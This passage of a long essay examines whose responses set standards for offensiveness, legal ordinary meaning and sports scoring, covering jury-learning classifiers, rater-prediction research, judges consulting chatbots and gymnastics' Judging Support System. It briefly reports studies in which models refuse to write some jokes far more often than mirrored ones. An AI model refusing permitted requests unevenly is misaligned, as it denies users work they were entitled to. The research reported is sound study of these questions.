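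It is also hard to tell sincere dissent from carelessness. Some raters were removed for giving every conversation the same label. That is sensible, but a rater who honestly found all 350 conversations harmless would have looked exactly like one who wasn't reading.

### A jury of predicted people

In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) built a classifier that makes its user choose whose judgment counts. They started with 107,620 social media comments, each rated for toxicity from 0 to 4 by five people from a pool of 17,280. When ratings of 1 or more were treated as toxic, the raters disagreed with each other 36% of the time.

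The model works rather like a film recommender. One part processes the comment, and another represents the individual rater and the rater's groups. Together they predict the score that rater would give a comment no one in the data has rated. The user then specifies a jury, such as six women and six men. The system draws many juries of twelve raters who fit that description, predicts each juror's score, averages the scores within each jury, and reports the median of those averages.

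Eighteen moderators of online communities designed juries for this system. The juries had 2.9 times the share of non-white people in the original dataset and 31.5 times the share of non-binary people, and this changed 14% of the verdicts. The system's predictions of individual jurors' ratings were off by 0.62 points on average, compared with 1.05 for an ordinary classifier that predicts the same rating for every juror.

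Giving a group a few more seats on the jury may change the verdict less than people expect. In one of Gordon and colleagues' scenarios, four of the twelve seats go to the group a news story is about. On the remark about the religious minority, four members and eight outsiders would cast about 4.4 votes for "offensive" on average, well short of a majority. The group would need seven seats to win a typical vote, so choosing the jury for a known disagreement like this one nearly decides the verdict.

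The jury is also a metaphor, since its jurors are predictions of how people would rate something on their own, and they don't hear evidence or change each other's minds as real jurors can. Their verdict is final only if someone with the authority to do so adopts it as a rule.

### Predicting individual raters in 2025 and 2026

Predicting individual raters' answers has since become a field with its own competitions. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) reports on one with fifteen teams. Its 2023 edition covered misogyny, hate speech and offensive language. The 2025 edition covered sarcasm, irony, paraphrase and logical inference, and set two tasks: predicting the distribution of a group's answers and predicting each person's answer. The three best systems predicted each person's answer first, then tallied those predictions to get the distribution.

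The winning system learned mostly from a person's earlier ratings. Adding facts such as age and gender hardly helped it, although another team found nationality and ethnicity useful. In *Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models* (2025), Sorensen, who co-developed the winning system, grouped raters by the values that seemed to explain their answers. These groups predicted ratings far better than the same number of demographic groups did. If this holds for offensive language, choosing a jury with the right mix of ages and races may not produce the right mix of opinions. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of the field, lists several datasets that record who the raters are, but only one of those it describes also records their racial attitudes and beliefs about free speech.

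Predicting individual raters' answers is still difficult. On the irony data, which had 506 raters, the best system got 28.9% of answers wrong, while predicting the most common answer for everyone got 31.6% wrong. The competition also tested predictions only for people whose earlier ratings the systems had seen, whereas most users of a website have never rated anything.

People who disagree with other raters are the main reason to model individuals, but the models predict them worst. Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026), in *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, ran 15 prediction methods on 46 datasets. Prediction error was larger for people who disagreed with other raters more often. On a scale from 0 to 4, one standard deviation more disagreement added about 0.4 to the average squared error. The number of ratings a person had supplied made no clear difference, so collecting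 more from each dissenter may not solve the problem. Some of these people may have been clicking at random, which would make them disagree often and be hard to predict. Even so, a predicted jury will probably be least accurate about the jurors its designer added for their different views.

General language models' judgments match some groups of people more closely than others. *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?* compared 11 models from 2024 or earlier with 100 human raters on how widely people would accept everyday moral rules. All 11 came closest to raters under 40. The paper also reports that the models were closer to raters with higher incomes, but this is less clear because three models came closest to those earning under $30,000.

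### The same joke from a different speaker

Perspective scored a sentence without information about who had said it to whom. Language models can use that information, and Kim, Son and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Counterfactual Unfairness in LLMs towards Identities through Humor*, tested how they do so. The researchers asked five models, including GPT-4o and Grok 4, for jokes by one kind of person about another, then swapped the two. Claude 3.5 Haiku refused to write a wealthy person's joke about a poor person 67.5 percentage points more often than the reverse. For white and Black people, GPT-4o's gap was 43.8 points. Grok 4's gaps were mostly small, but it had a 25-point gap for the same pair.

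Another test kept the joke the same and changed only the identities of the speaker and listener. The models rated the speaker's intention as malicious (+1), uncertain (0) or benign (−1). Even for jokes that didn't mention any group, Claude's average rating was 0.77 higher when an able-bodied person told the joke to a disabled person than when the roles were reversed. Across all pairs of identities, the average gap for such jokes was between 0.07 and 0.20, depending on the model. It rose to between 0.29 and 0.39 for jokes that insulted a third group.

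Kim and colleagues treat all these gaps as unfair, on the principle that changing only a person's identity shouldn't change a model's answer. The principle is convincing for jokes that mention no group. If an able-bodied man tells a disabled friend the library joke, his being able-bodied is no evidence of malice.

The principle is harder to accept for jokes that mock the other person's group. Many people think it matters whether a joke "punches up" at the powerful or "punches down" at the weak, as Kim and colleagues point out. On this view, x in the original formula is the whole act of one person saying the sentence to another, so two acts can differ in offensiveness even when the words are identical. A gap of zero therefore isn't obviously the right answer, though the models' gaps could still be too large or rest on crude stereotypes about who is weak. Measuring a model's bias here requires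 first deciding how much the speaker's identity should count.

### Do the targets have the last word?

Some people think that members of a group have special authority over whether a remark about the group is offensive. One reason is that they often know more, which gives them expert authority. They recognise codes and old insults that outsiders miss. Gordon and colleagues suggest, for example, that LGBTQ+ people may be better informed about transphobic comments than the general public.

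Another reason to defer to the targets of an insult is that they are harmed when it is wrongly dismissed, while the outsider who dismisses it is not. This is a good argument for giving them the final decision on what a website removes, but it doesn't show that their verdicts are always correct.

The most ambitious view gives a remark's targets constitutive authority, so that the remark is offensive if and only if it would offend most of them. But a corrupt minister is the target of a newspaper report about his bribes, and his sincere outrage doesn't make the report offensive. Restricting the authority to groups with a history of mistreatment seems sensible, but then whose responses count depends on a judgment about who has been wronged, and that judgment isn't itself a response of the targets.

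Mistreatment can also dull people's responses. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* reports that, other things being equal, identifying as LGBTQ+ multiplied the odds that a participant would call a comment toxic by 1.64. Regularly seeing other people attacked multiplied the odds by about 0.78, perhaps because those participants had got used to it. If the chance started at 50%, the first would raise it to 62% and the second would lower it to 44%. If a group has heard an insult so often that its members no longer react, it would be perverse to conclude that the insult is no longer offensive. This is a serious problem for the ambitious version, and even someone entirely on the targets' side can raise it.

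The main alternative is to ask how a reasonable person would respond, much as courts ask how an ordinary reader would understand a word. A reasonable person is less touchy than the woman on the bus and less prejudiced than the people in the town. But this test depends on what "reasonable" means. If it means typical, the answer for the remark about the religious minority is again 26%. If it means responding as the remark deserves, the test is the same as the merit reading.

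On the merit reading, both the majority and the targets can be wrong, and their reactions are evidence of whether the remark merits offence. The targets' reactions are usually better evidence. Suppose 90% of the religious minority still find the remark offensive after hearing the speaker's explanation. An outsider who isn't offended has little reason to trust his own reaction over theirs unless he can point to a mistake, such as that they misheard a word or didn't realise the speaker was quoting someone in order to criticise him.

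### Who may choose the jury?

Once someone has chosen the reference group, an AI evaluator can estimate the group's reaction to millions of comments that no member has read, and spare members from reading the worst of them. It can show which comments divide the group. It can also explain to an outsider what "14/88" means, which gives him a reason he can check. Sap and colleagues think such explanations could help human moderators more than unexplained scores.

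Better prediction won't settle how to weight the raters, though. Even a perfect model of every rater would predict only that the remark offends 90% of the group and 10% of everyone else, and the disagreement about weighting started from those same figures.

Gordon and colleagues hold that developers have a responsibility to make the choice openly. In their example, the owner of a news-sharing site tries out several juries, then brings in community members, who agree on one together. This works well for a small forum, such as one for gay teenagers that fills every jury seat with gay teenagers. The jury's verdicts are final on that forum because members accept the rule and can leave, but the verdicts don't bind anyone elsewhere. Perspective, by contrast, used one scoring model for many publishers and handled 500 million requests a day at its peak. The people whose comments it scored had no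 say in who the raters were. A site owner's claim to choose the jury alone gets weaker as it becomes harder for people to leave the site.

Whoever chooses the jurors can also manipulate the verdict. Gordon and colleagues' system can find the smallest change to a jury that would reverse its decision. This is a good way to test how fragile a verdict is, but it would be just as useful to an owner who wants a particular answer. An owner could also pick jurors by their beliefs about free speech, which predict their ratings of anti-Black posts fairly well, and present the panel as balanced.

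A site can guard against this by settling the jury's makeup and publishing it before anyone sees the verdicts. It should also let people appeal to real members of the chosen group, especially when the predicted vote is close, because a few wrong predictions about dissenters could then reverse the result.

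## Asking a chatbot what "landscaping" means in court

Courts, like website operators, ask how people would respond to words, and the answer can determine who pays for an injury or how long someone spends in prison. In 2024 an American appeals judge suggested that chatbots might help judges find out what ordinary people mean by a word.

### Snell's trampoline

James Snell, a landscaper in Fairhope, Alabama, sank a family's trampoline into their back garden, according to the Eleventh Circuit's opinion in *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance Company* (2024). He dug a pit, put in drains, and built retaining walls of concrete block with a wooden cap. A few years later, a girl fell off the trampoline and hit her face on the wood. Her father sued Snell, whose insurer refused to defend him. The policy covered only injuries arising from "landscaping" and didn't define the word.

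Kevin Newsom, one of the three appeal judges, started with dictionaries. A definition that required landscaping to be natural would exclude walkways and accent lights, and one that required it to make a place look better would exclude regrading a yard to keep water out of the basement. Newsom had once regraded his own yard, which did nothing for its looks, and he had definitely thought of that as landscaping. He then looked at photographs of Snell's work. They didn't look much like landscaping to him, but he couldn't say why, and he didn't want to decide a case on gut instinct.

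More or less on a whim, Newsom had a clerk ask ChatGPT for the ordinary meaning of "landscaping". The answer matched his own sense of the word: changes to outdoor space for aesthetic or practical purposes, including paths, fences and water features. They also asked ChatGPT and Google's Bard whether installing an in-ground trampoline is landscaping. ChatGPT's answer was that it can be. Bard's was that it depends on how broadly you define the word, and that there is no right or wrong answer.

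The court ruled for the insurer without settling what "landscaping" means. Snell's insurance application had asked whether he built or put up any recreational or playground equipment, and he had ticked "No". Under Alabama law the application is part of the policy, so the judges decided the case on that answer. Newsom agreed with the ruling and described his experiment in a separate, non-binding opinion.

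He argued mainly that chatbots learn from vast amounts of everyday writing, from novels to comment threads, so they can predict how ordinary people use words. They are also cheap, and a judge can publish the questions and answers, whereas judges rarely explain why they chose one dictionary definition over another. He wanted judges to use chatbots alongside dictionaries, and later decided that judges should ask them only what a word means, not whether it applies to the facts.

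Newsom may not have learned anything new from the chatbots. ChatGPT defined landscaping as "altering the visible features of an area of land", and Bard's definition was nearly identical. Snell's lawyers had already quoted Wikipedia's definition, "any activity that modifies the visible features of an area of land". Both chatbots may have repeated Wikipedia, or something based on it. If so, their answers gave Newsom one more reference-work definition rather than evidence of how millions of people use the word.

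### Later cases

In *United States v. Deleon* (2024), the Eleventh Circuit considered the case of a robber who had pointed a gun at a cashier. Federal guidelines recommend a longer sentence if a robber "physically restrained" someone. The court held that its earlier decisions required the increase. Newsom agreed but doubted that those decisions were right, according to The Lawyer Mag's *US 11th Circuit judge explores AI's role in interpreting multi-word legal terms*.

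This time Newsom asked three chatbots the same question several times. Pruss and Allen's *Against AI Jurisprudence* (2025) reports that they consistently answered that physical restraint requires tangible force, through bodily contact or some device. Their answers matched the dictionaries and the view Newsom already held, but precedent prevented him from acting on it.

In *Ross v. United States* (2025), a case in the District of Columbia's highest court about a dog left in a hot car, a dissenting judge asked ChatGPT whether those conditions would harm a dog, as a rough check on whether the danger was common knowledge. Common knowledge depends on what people think, so a chatbot trained on what people write is better placed to assess it than to assess whether heat harms a dog, which doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. But the judge's question was about harm, so a "yes" is an answer about harm,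 not about common knowledge.

Judges in Colombia, India and Pakistan have also used chatbots to interpret law, according to *Large Language Models for Legal Interpretation?* (Waldon, Schneider and colleagues, 2025).

### A poll of 100 ordinary speakers

During the Supreme Court argument in *Facebook v. Duguid*, Chief Justice John Roberts suggested that the most useful way to settle questions of ordinary meaning would probably be to poll 100 ordinary speakers of English. It is hard to see how nearly all speakers could be wrong about what their own word ordinarily means. But a poll would not settle whether Snell's retaining wall was strong enough, because a hundred people can easily be wrong about that.

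This makes ordinary meaning look response-dependent. Under the original formula, a job is landscaping in the ordinary sense if and only if ordinary speakers would call it "landscaping" once they understood what it involved.

You still have to say which speakers set the standard. Newsom asked ChatGPT what "toboggan" means and its answer mentioned only the sled, but in parts of the American South the word can also mean a woolly hat. If an Alabama shop insured its stock of toboggans, a national poll could give the wrong answer. The date matters too, because courts give words the meaning they had when the parties or the legislature adopted the text. Snell's policy dates from 2017, so the poll should cover the speakers of 2017. Some philosophers similarly tie the standard for "red" to people as they actually are now.

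A poll also needs a rule for interpreting the result. Suppose 55 of the 100 say sinking a trampoline isn't landscaping and 45 say it is. You could conclude that Snell loses, or that the word is ambiguous. Courts commonly read ambiguous insurance terms in the customer's favour, and the judges in *Snell* were willing to do so for the sake of argument. So Snell could still have a good claim even if most of the people polled disagreed with him.

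Judges who put ordinary meaning first, known as textualists, don't always want a poll. Justice Antonin Scalia defined ordinary meaning as what words convey to *reasonable* people, and Amy Coney Barrett has called it a construct based on hypothetical readers. Both views are closer to the qualified-judge reading. As Pruss and Allen point out, it is hard to see how anyone could study a hypothetical reader empirically.

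The two approaches diverged in *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), a case about a 1964 law against firing people because of their sex. Justice Samuel Alito argued that a survey of every American in 1964 would have found hardly anyone who thought the law covered sexual orientation. The majority replied, in effect, that an employer who fires a man for being attracted to men, but wouldn't fire a woman for it, is firing him because of his sex. People can understand every word of a rule and still not see what follows from it, so asking them what a word means may give a different result from asking them how the rule applies.

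### Fifteen models and nine ways to ask

If the poll is the right standard, a chatbot could replace it as long as its answers match what people would say. Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Prompting from the bench*, using 138 short insurance disputes. In an earlier study, 1,338 American native speakers had said whether the policy covered the loss, with about 30 answers per dispute. The team put the same disputes to 15 models, phrasing each question nine ways. Some phrasings only changed the order of "yes" and "no", while others asked whether the model agreed or disagreed with a statement.

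In 2,061 of the 2,070 model-dispute pairs, the model changed its answer at least once across the nine phrasings. When asked a plain yes-or-no question, three models each gave the same answer to all 138 disputes, which the team compares to a stopped clock.

The figure of 2,061 is a little less damning than it sounds, because one of the nine phrasings was a double negative, asking whether the model disagreed that the customer was *not* covered. Many people would find that confusing, and no sensible judge would ask it. GPT-4, the strongest model in the test, gave the same answer to at least seven of the nine phrasings in 125 of the 138 disputes. But the weaker models also had trouble with simpler changes. Changing "is covered" to "is not covered" shifted the share of disputes in which the largest Llama models favoured coverage by about 45 percentage points. A lawyer who wanted a particular answer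 could keep rewording the question until the model gave it.

The team also checked whether the models were more likely to answer "covered" when more people had. The link was strongest for GPT-4 with the plain question, where the model's likelihood of answering "covered" accounted for 60% of the variation in people's answers across disputes (R² = 0.60). With the cut-off that best fitted the human data, GPT-4 predicted the majority's answer 83% of the time, compared with 61% for always answering "covered".

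Even a model that could predict people's answers perfectly might not get an R² of 1. The team used the probabilities of the model's "yes" and "no" to estimate the share of people who would say "covered". But a model that could predict that 60% of people would say yes could reasonably answer "yes" every time, which would make the estimate 100%. With only 30 people per dispute, chance can also easily move the human percentage by nine percentage points.

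One of GPT-4's worst mistakes is also open to interpretation. An artist fills her bathtub with paint, the tub cracks, and the paint ruins her walls. Her policy covers damage from an "escape of water" from an "internal source". Only 17% of people said she was covered, but GPT-4 strongly favoured coverage. People may have said no because paint isn't water, but the prompt's instruction was to consider how ordinary speakers would understand "internal source", and a bathtub plausibly is one.

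Purushothama and colleagues think that an error rate of one in six defeats the purpose of consulting a model. That depends on how well judges do without one. Their paper describes a study by Martínez, based on real American cases, in which GPT-4 agreed with the majority of laypeople 78% of the time. Martínez concluded that models can track ordinary people's views at least as well as courts do. If so, a model that is wrong about a fifth of the time could still improve a judge's guess about how ordinary people would understand a word.

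### Simulating 2,835 people

Kruse (2025), in *The ordinary meaning bot*, reached a much more favourable conclusion with GPT-4o. In a 2020 survey, the legal scholar Kevin Tobia asked 2,835 people whether each of 25 things, from a truck to a pair of crutches, is a vehicle. The question comes from a classic puzzle about what a "no vehicles in the park" sign prohibits.

Kruse asked GPT-4o to predict how people would answer, rather than asking it what "vehicle" means. Kruse invented 2,835 people with realistic ages, educations and other traits, and sorted them into groups of 25 similar people. For each group, GPT-4o predicted how many members would call each object a vehicle, choosing from seven ranges between "(almost) none" and "(almost) all". Kruse also told the model that people who take online surveys don't always pay attention. Kruse repeated the simulation 50 times and found no statistically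 significant difference from Tobia's results (p = 0.915).

| | Purushothama and colleagues | Kruse |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 15, including GPT-4 | GPT-4o |
| Material | 138 insurance disputes | 25 possible vehicles |
| People | 1,338 | 2,835 |
| The model had to | Answer the question itself | Predict people's answers |
| Best match | R² = 0.60 | p = 0.915 |

A p-value of 0.915 means that if the real and simulated percentages came from the same distribution, a gap at least as large as the one Kruse found would turn up 91.5% of the time. It does not mean that the two sets agree 91.5% of the time. The test did not detect a difference, but a weak enough test would miss almost any difference.

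This test was weak because it apparently compared only two lists of 25 percentages, even though thousands of people took the survey. It finds the cut-off at which the lists differ most in how many objects fall below it. With lists of this length, a p-value of 0.915 means the largest gap was four objects, and the gap has to reach ten before p falls below the usual 0.05. GPT-4o could have wrongly predicted that most people would call nine extra objects vehicles and still have passed.

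The test also doesn't account for which percentage belongs to which object. If GPT-4o had swapped the figures for cars and crutches, the p-value would have been the same. Kruse's chart is better evidence, since it shows the real and predicted percentages close together for nearly every object.

Tobia's survey had been public for years, and Kruse admits that GPT-4o's training data may have included it. He replies that an earlier study by Engel and McAdams asked GPT directly for the overall percentages, which Tobia had published, and got a worse match (p = 0.28). If the model were just reproducing memorized answers, the direct question should have worked better. That is a reasonable point, but a model can have memorized data and still need the right prompt to reproduce it. A more convincing test would use a new survey about a different word and fix the prompt before anyone saw the results.

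The models in these tests are also old by AI standards. GPT-4 came out in 2023, and GPT-4o and the newest of the other models came out in 2024. Purushothama and colleagues mention that in a follow-up, GPT-5 was much more consistent across phrasings when it reasoned before answering, but it still didn't match people's judgments well. Inconsistency may therefore be easier to fix than the mismatch with people's judgments.

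Courts could also combine models' answers with people's. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) describes methods for experiments that use human answers to correct for errors in simulated ones. Under explicit assumptions, these methods give more precise results at lower cost than using people alone. A similar method might let a court draw a more precise estimate from Roberts's 100 speakers, though someone would still have to poll them.

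### If the prediction were perfect

Pruss and Allen are willing to assume that models can get very close to predicting any such poll perfectly, but they still think that judges shouldn't let a model decide cases.

One reason is that someone has to write the question. If you ask whether a baby stroller is a vehicle, some people will say yes, since it carries someone. If you mention the sign and the park, fewer will, and fewer still if you add that the rule is meant to protect children from traffic. A perfect model would predict the answers to all three questions, but that wouldn't settle which question the judge should use to interpret the law. Pruss and Allen think choosing the context is a value judgment. Courts could agree on a standard prompt, like the locked wording in Kruse's bot, but then whoever writes the prompt makes that judgment.

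Their other reason is about legitimacy. The US Constitution makes it the job of judges to decide cases. A judge who flipped a coin would remove all personal bias from the result but wouldn't be doing that job. Pruss and Allen think the same is true of a judge who hands the decision to a model, or to a poll of real people. So their argument also applies to Roberts's 100 speakers, and it would still apply if the technology improved.

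A poll can be undemocratic even when the alternative is an unelected judge. Citizens have already had their say through the legislators who passed the law. Nobody gave 100 strangers the power to decide what that law requires of one person, and they haven't heard that person's side. Jurors are ordinary people too, but they have that power by law and must hear the evidence first.

The argument seems right about handing the decision to a chatbot, but Newsom explicitly says no judge should do that. Pruss and Allen expect judges to use chatbots' answers about "vehicle" as one flawed source of evidence, but rule out asking a chatbot whether the parent with the stroller broke the rule. The two sides are fairly close in principle.

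In practice, it is hard to separate defining a term from deciding the case. Once you accept that physical restraint requires tangible force, and that the robber never touched the cashier, little is left to decide in *Deleon*. But a dictionary definition could settle the case just as completely, and we wouldn't say that the dictionary had decided it. The judge still seems to be the one deciding, because the judge could have rejected the definition and has to defend relying on it.

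There is also a good reason to care what ordinary people would say, which is that people should be able to find out what the law prohibits before they are punished for it. If 95 out of 100 speakers would think that "physically restrained" requires some kind of contact, it seems unfair to lengthen a prison sentence by relying on a meaning that only lawyers would see. An accurate prediction of their answers would then be important evidence because of the duty to give fair warning, not because the model has any authority.

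The democratic objection is weaker for contracts like Snell's, because their terms come from an agreement between two parties, not from a legislature. *Generative Interpretation* (2024), by the law professors Yonathan Arbel and David Hoffman, is about contracts. *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2026) summarises one of its examples, in which models measured how close different events are in meaning to "flood" in an insurance policy, and heavy rain came out closer than a burst pipe. Arbel and Hoffman claim that this method is good enough for many cases in which courts now use more expensive ones. The parties could even name a chatbot in the contract and agree to accept its reading, which would then be final between them whether or not it was correct.

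Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein, in *Generative Misinterpretation*, reply that people who call a chatbot's answers "good enough" assume what they still have to show. They see a reliability gap, because small changes to the prompt or the model can reverse the answer, and an epistemic gap, because nobody has shown that the answers measure meaning at all. To illustrate the second gap, they imagine a well-designed survey that asks people who eat breakfast cereal how hot the surface of the sun is, which would not measure the sun's temperature however many people answered.

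The example works less well for words, because what speakers think "landscaping" covers is at least close to what it does cover, whereas what people think about the sun has no effect on its temperature. If ordinary meaning depends on speakers' responses, a survey of speakers measures roughly the right thing, and the remaining gap is between the model and the speakers, which testing can close. Grimmelman and colleagues themselves note that courts have come to accept consumer surveys in trademark cases. Unlike Pruss and Allen's objection, much of theirs could be resolved by better models and proper testing.

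They also argue that we accept judges' opinions because a judge has worked from the sources to a conclusion, and that a model can produce an equally persuasive opinion without doing that work. An experiment by Posner and Saran makes it harder to say what that work should involve. They gave GPT-4o a simulated war-crimes appeal that 31 American federal judges had already decided in an earlier study. The judges tended to favour a sympathetic defendant, though sympathy was legally irrelevant. GPT-4o ignored sympathy and followed precedent, as law students had done. You could conclude that it was a better judge than the judges, or that it applied a student's idea of judging, and knowing exactly how often it followed precedent wouldn't tell you which.

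Waldon and colleagues suggest a use that avoids much of this dispute. They think judges could use a chatbot to find arguments they had overlooked, but shouldn't ask it what a word means. A judge might learn from a chatbot, for example, that people speak of being "restrained" by a court order, which involves no touching. The judge can then consider whether "physically" rules out that sense. A bad argument does little harm, because the judge can see that it is bad without trusting the chatbot.

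### Does use fix meaning?

Roberts's poll rests on the idea that a community's use of a word determines what it means. The best-known source of this idea is Ludwig Wittgenstein, who wrote that in a large class of cases the meaning of a word is its use in the language.

In 1982 the philosopher Saul Kripke drew a puzzle from Wittgenstein's work. Suppose you have never added numbers as large as 57. Your past answers are consistent with meaning addition by "plus", but also with meaning "quus", which gives the same result as addition when both numbers are below 57 and 5 otherwise. Nothing about you alone seems to settle which one you mean. On Kripke's reading of Wittgenstein, we say that someone means addition when their answers agree with the community's often enough, and we correct them when they don't.

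"Landscaping" raises a similar problem. One meaning might cover lawns, patios and sunken trampolines, and another only lawns and patios. If hardly anyone had ever classified a sunken trampoline, people's past use would fit both meanings. The 100 speakers would then be extending the word to a new case rather than reporting its existing meaning. If they split evenly, the court would still have to decide who pays, but there may be no answer for a judge or a chatbot to discover, and Bard was arguably right to say so.

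Kripke denied that the right answer to a sum is, by definition, whatever nearly everyone would say. If almost everybody made the same mistake in a long addition, they would all be wrong. It is much harder to describe a case in which almost everybody is wrong about what counts as landscaping, because we can't check that answer the way we can check a sum.

Wittgenstein also thought that speakers agree in the language they use, which is different from agreeing in their opinions. A landscaper shows what he means by "landscaping" when he advertises, quotes for and bills a job, but he may give a bad definition if a pollster asks for one. Purushothama and colleagues suspect that chatbots draw more on what people say about words than on how they use them. If so, a judge might learn more from a thousand landscapers' invoices than from asking ChatGPT for a definition.

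A chatbot may now have written some of those invoices. Suppose a chatbot writes an advertisement that offers "landscaping, including sunken trampolines". If the landscaper publishes it and customers hire him to do both, he has used "landscaping" to include sunken trampolines, even though a chatbot wrote the ad. AI-written text can become part of a community's usage when people adopt it and act on it. A thousand AI-written web pages that nobody reads don't change how anyone uses the word, but they can still end up in a model's training data. A definition might then appear common in later models' output because earlier models kept repeating it.

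Newsom thought it almost inconceivable that someone would deliberately flood the training data to win a case, since one model had learned from more than 400 billion words. But chatbots could fill the internet with one definition without anyone planning it. Courts have some protection, because they look for the meaning a word had when the text was adopted. Snell took out his policy in 2017, years before ChatGPT existed, so what chatbots write now can't change what "landscaping" meant in it.

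A policy written in 2035 could be read differently if landscapers and insurers had all adopted ChatGPT's broad definition by then. That definition would be the ordinary meaning, even if it had been too broad in 2024. The chatbot would have changed the word's meaning by changing how people use it, much as a flood of glossy pictures could change what people like.

There are two reasons to leave chatbots out of Roberts's poll, even though they use most words as people do and developers correct them when they don't. One is that it would be hard to say how many speakers they are. If every conversation counted as a separate speaker, one company's training choices could outweigh the answers of everyone in Alabama. The simpler reason is that courts look for the ordinary meaning largely because people, unlike chatbots, have to live by the rules and contracts that use the words.

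## AI scores in judged sports

In gymnastics, figure skating and halfpipe snowboarding, judges decide who wins, and a tenth of a point can separate a medal from fifth place. Their scores are final even if the judges missed something.

### Where AI judging stands in late 2026

In January 2025 the X Games, an American extreme-sports event, tried out an AI judge on men's halfpipe snowboarding in Aspen. The AI's scores didn't count, and the human panel decided the medals.

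Halfpipe judging is difficult to automate because judges usually give each run one overall mark, with no formula for weighing an extra metre of height against a cleaner landing. An AI could learn the trade-off from past panels' scores, but then, like the model trained on caption votes, it would only be predicting a panel's scores. If it picked a different podium from the judges, the rankings alone couldn't show which was wrong.

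Parts of a performance are easier to measure. Before the 2026 Winter Olympics, AIhub's *AI is coming to Olympic judging* (2026) described plans for systems that could measure height and take-off angle in events like halfpipe, and count rotations in figure skating. At the Games, the official timekeeper, Omega, used 14 cameras to measure the height, length and rotation of skaters' jumps. But it gave the data to broadcasters, not judges, according to Axios' *AI could help judge Olympic figure skating* (2026). ISU's *Balancing Tradition and Innovation* (2026) reports that the skating federation has since announced AI tools to support judges, which it may later build into the formal scoring.

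Gymnastics has gone furthest in using AI to score. According to Government Technology, Morinari Watanabe, soon to be president of the sport's world federation, joked to an executive at the technology company Fujitsu in 2015 that robots would soon be judging. Two years later, the federation and Fujitsu began developing the Judging Support System (JSS).

Four to eight cameras surround each apparatus. World Gymnastics' *AI Description* explains that a trained model finds the gymnast's joints in the images, and a second program identifies the element from how the joints move. The second program follows rules that people wrote from the Code of Points, the sport's rulebook. This part of JSS therefore applies a definition of each element, unlike a reward model, which learns what raters prefer.

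According to Fujitsu, in 2019 the senior officials who oversee the judges could consult JSS on four apparatus, and only when a team had queried a score or the officials had blocked one. The timeline in World Gymnastics' *Judging Support System (JSS)* shows that it covered all ten by 2023. At the October 2026 world championships in Rotterdam, judging officials could use its analysis on all ten during the competition, but people still set every final score, according to Life.ru's *Международная федерация гимнастики хочет заменить судей на ИИ* (2026), a Russian report of an interview Watanabe gave to The Athletic.

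The federation says on its page that JSS does not replace judges. Watanabe hopes it eventually will, except in a few disputed cases. He wanted to use it at the Tokyo and Paris Olympics, but Omega has exclusive rights to Olympic timing and scoring until 2032. He is now aiming for Los Angeles in 2028.

### One floor routine, scored in parts

Suppose a gymnast called Mira performs a floor routine that includes a double somersault with a straight body. Her difficulty score adds up the value of what she did. Her execution score starts at 10, and judges subtract points for faults. On women's floor, the faults they subtract for include weak artistry, such as dancing that ignores the music. (Rhythmic gymnastics has a separate artistry mark.)

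In this example, which uses invented figures, the somersault is worth 0.6 with a straight body and 0.4 with a bent one, and "straight" means a hip angle of at least 150 degrees. The judges think Mira's body was straight, but the system measures 148 degrees.

| Part of the score | Judged by eye | With the measured angle |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty | 5.8 | 5.6 |
| Execution, before artistry | 8.5 | 8.5 |
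| Artistry faults | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| Total | 13.9 | 13.7 |

The hip angle doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the routine, and cameras will probably measure it more accurately than a judge who sees the somersault once, at full speed. But cameras make errors too. If the system's errors have a standard deviation of about 2 degrees, a reading of 148 leaves roughly a 16% chance that Mira's hip angle was really at least 150. If the federation wanted to be 95% sure before taking points away, it would downgrade her only for a reading below about 146.7.

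Camera measurements can't determine whether the federation should draw the line at 150 degrees. *Calling Balls and Strikes* (2026) similarly argues that umpires' calls in baseball, often treated as the model of mechanical judging, also depend on shared practices and unwritten principles about how people should play the game. Gymnastics judges presumably had practices like these for deciding when a body was straight enough. A program needs an explicit rule, and whoever writes that rule is deciding what the sport rewards. The federation (FIG) describes writing these rules, which it calls "Element Recognition Criteria", as a fundamental part of developing JSS.

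Rick McCharles, a gymnastics coach who supports the project, complains in *Worlds 2026 Rotterdam Fujitsu Judging Support System Webinar Summary* (2026) that the software can't analyse curved lines of the body. He assumes that it led to harsher decisions at the Rotterdam championships about straight and piked positions, including some that judges had accepted weeks earlier. He calls this unethical and unfair.

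McCharles acknowledges that he is assuming the cause, and judges could have become stricter for other reasons. But the explanation is plausible. A model built from joints might represent a gently curved back as a straight line with a bend at the hips, and so treat two different shapes alike. Even if every measurement was correct, gymnasts who had trained under the looser standard could reasonably object to the timing of the change, because nobody had warned them.

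Mira's 0.4 for artistry is different. Software could check whether she hits her poses on the beat, but a routine can be on the beat and still be dull. Whether it is dull depends on how people respond to it, or on how they should respond.

The International Gymnastics Federation (FIG) examines its human judges in artistry in at least some disciplines. Under FIG's *General Judges' Rules* (2026), a judge in the top category needs an "excellent" result in difficulty but only "very good" in execution and artistry. A technical committee compiles the exams. An AI trained on enough expert marks might pass one, but only by predicting the experts' marks well.

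### Hart's game of scorer's discretion

In *The Concept of Law* (1961), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart considers what changes when a game gets an official scorer. The players no longer keep score themselves, and the scorer's final ruling ends their arguments. But the scoring rule stays the same. If a goal means that the ball crossed the line, the scorer is still supposed to say whether it did, and can get it wrong.

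Rod Symington, a squash rules official, once saw a top referee overrule another official on the score, although everyone in the arena knew the referee was mistaken. Symington comments that under the rules the referee was right even when he was wrong. I think Hart would say instead that the referee was wrong but his ruling still counted.

Hart then imagines a game called "scorer's discretion", in which the score is whatever the scorer says, so the scorer can't be wrong. A fan who shouts "that was a goal!" at an ordinary football match is applying the same rule as the referee, but in scorer's discretion the fan can only predict what the scorer will say. Hart was arguing against the claim that the law is whatever the courts say it is, which he thought confused the two games.

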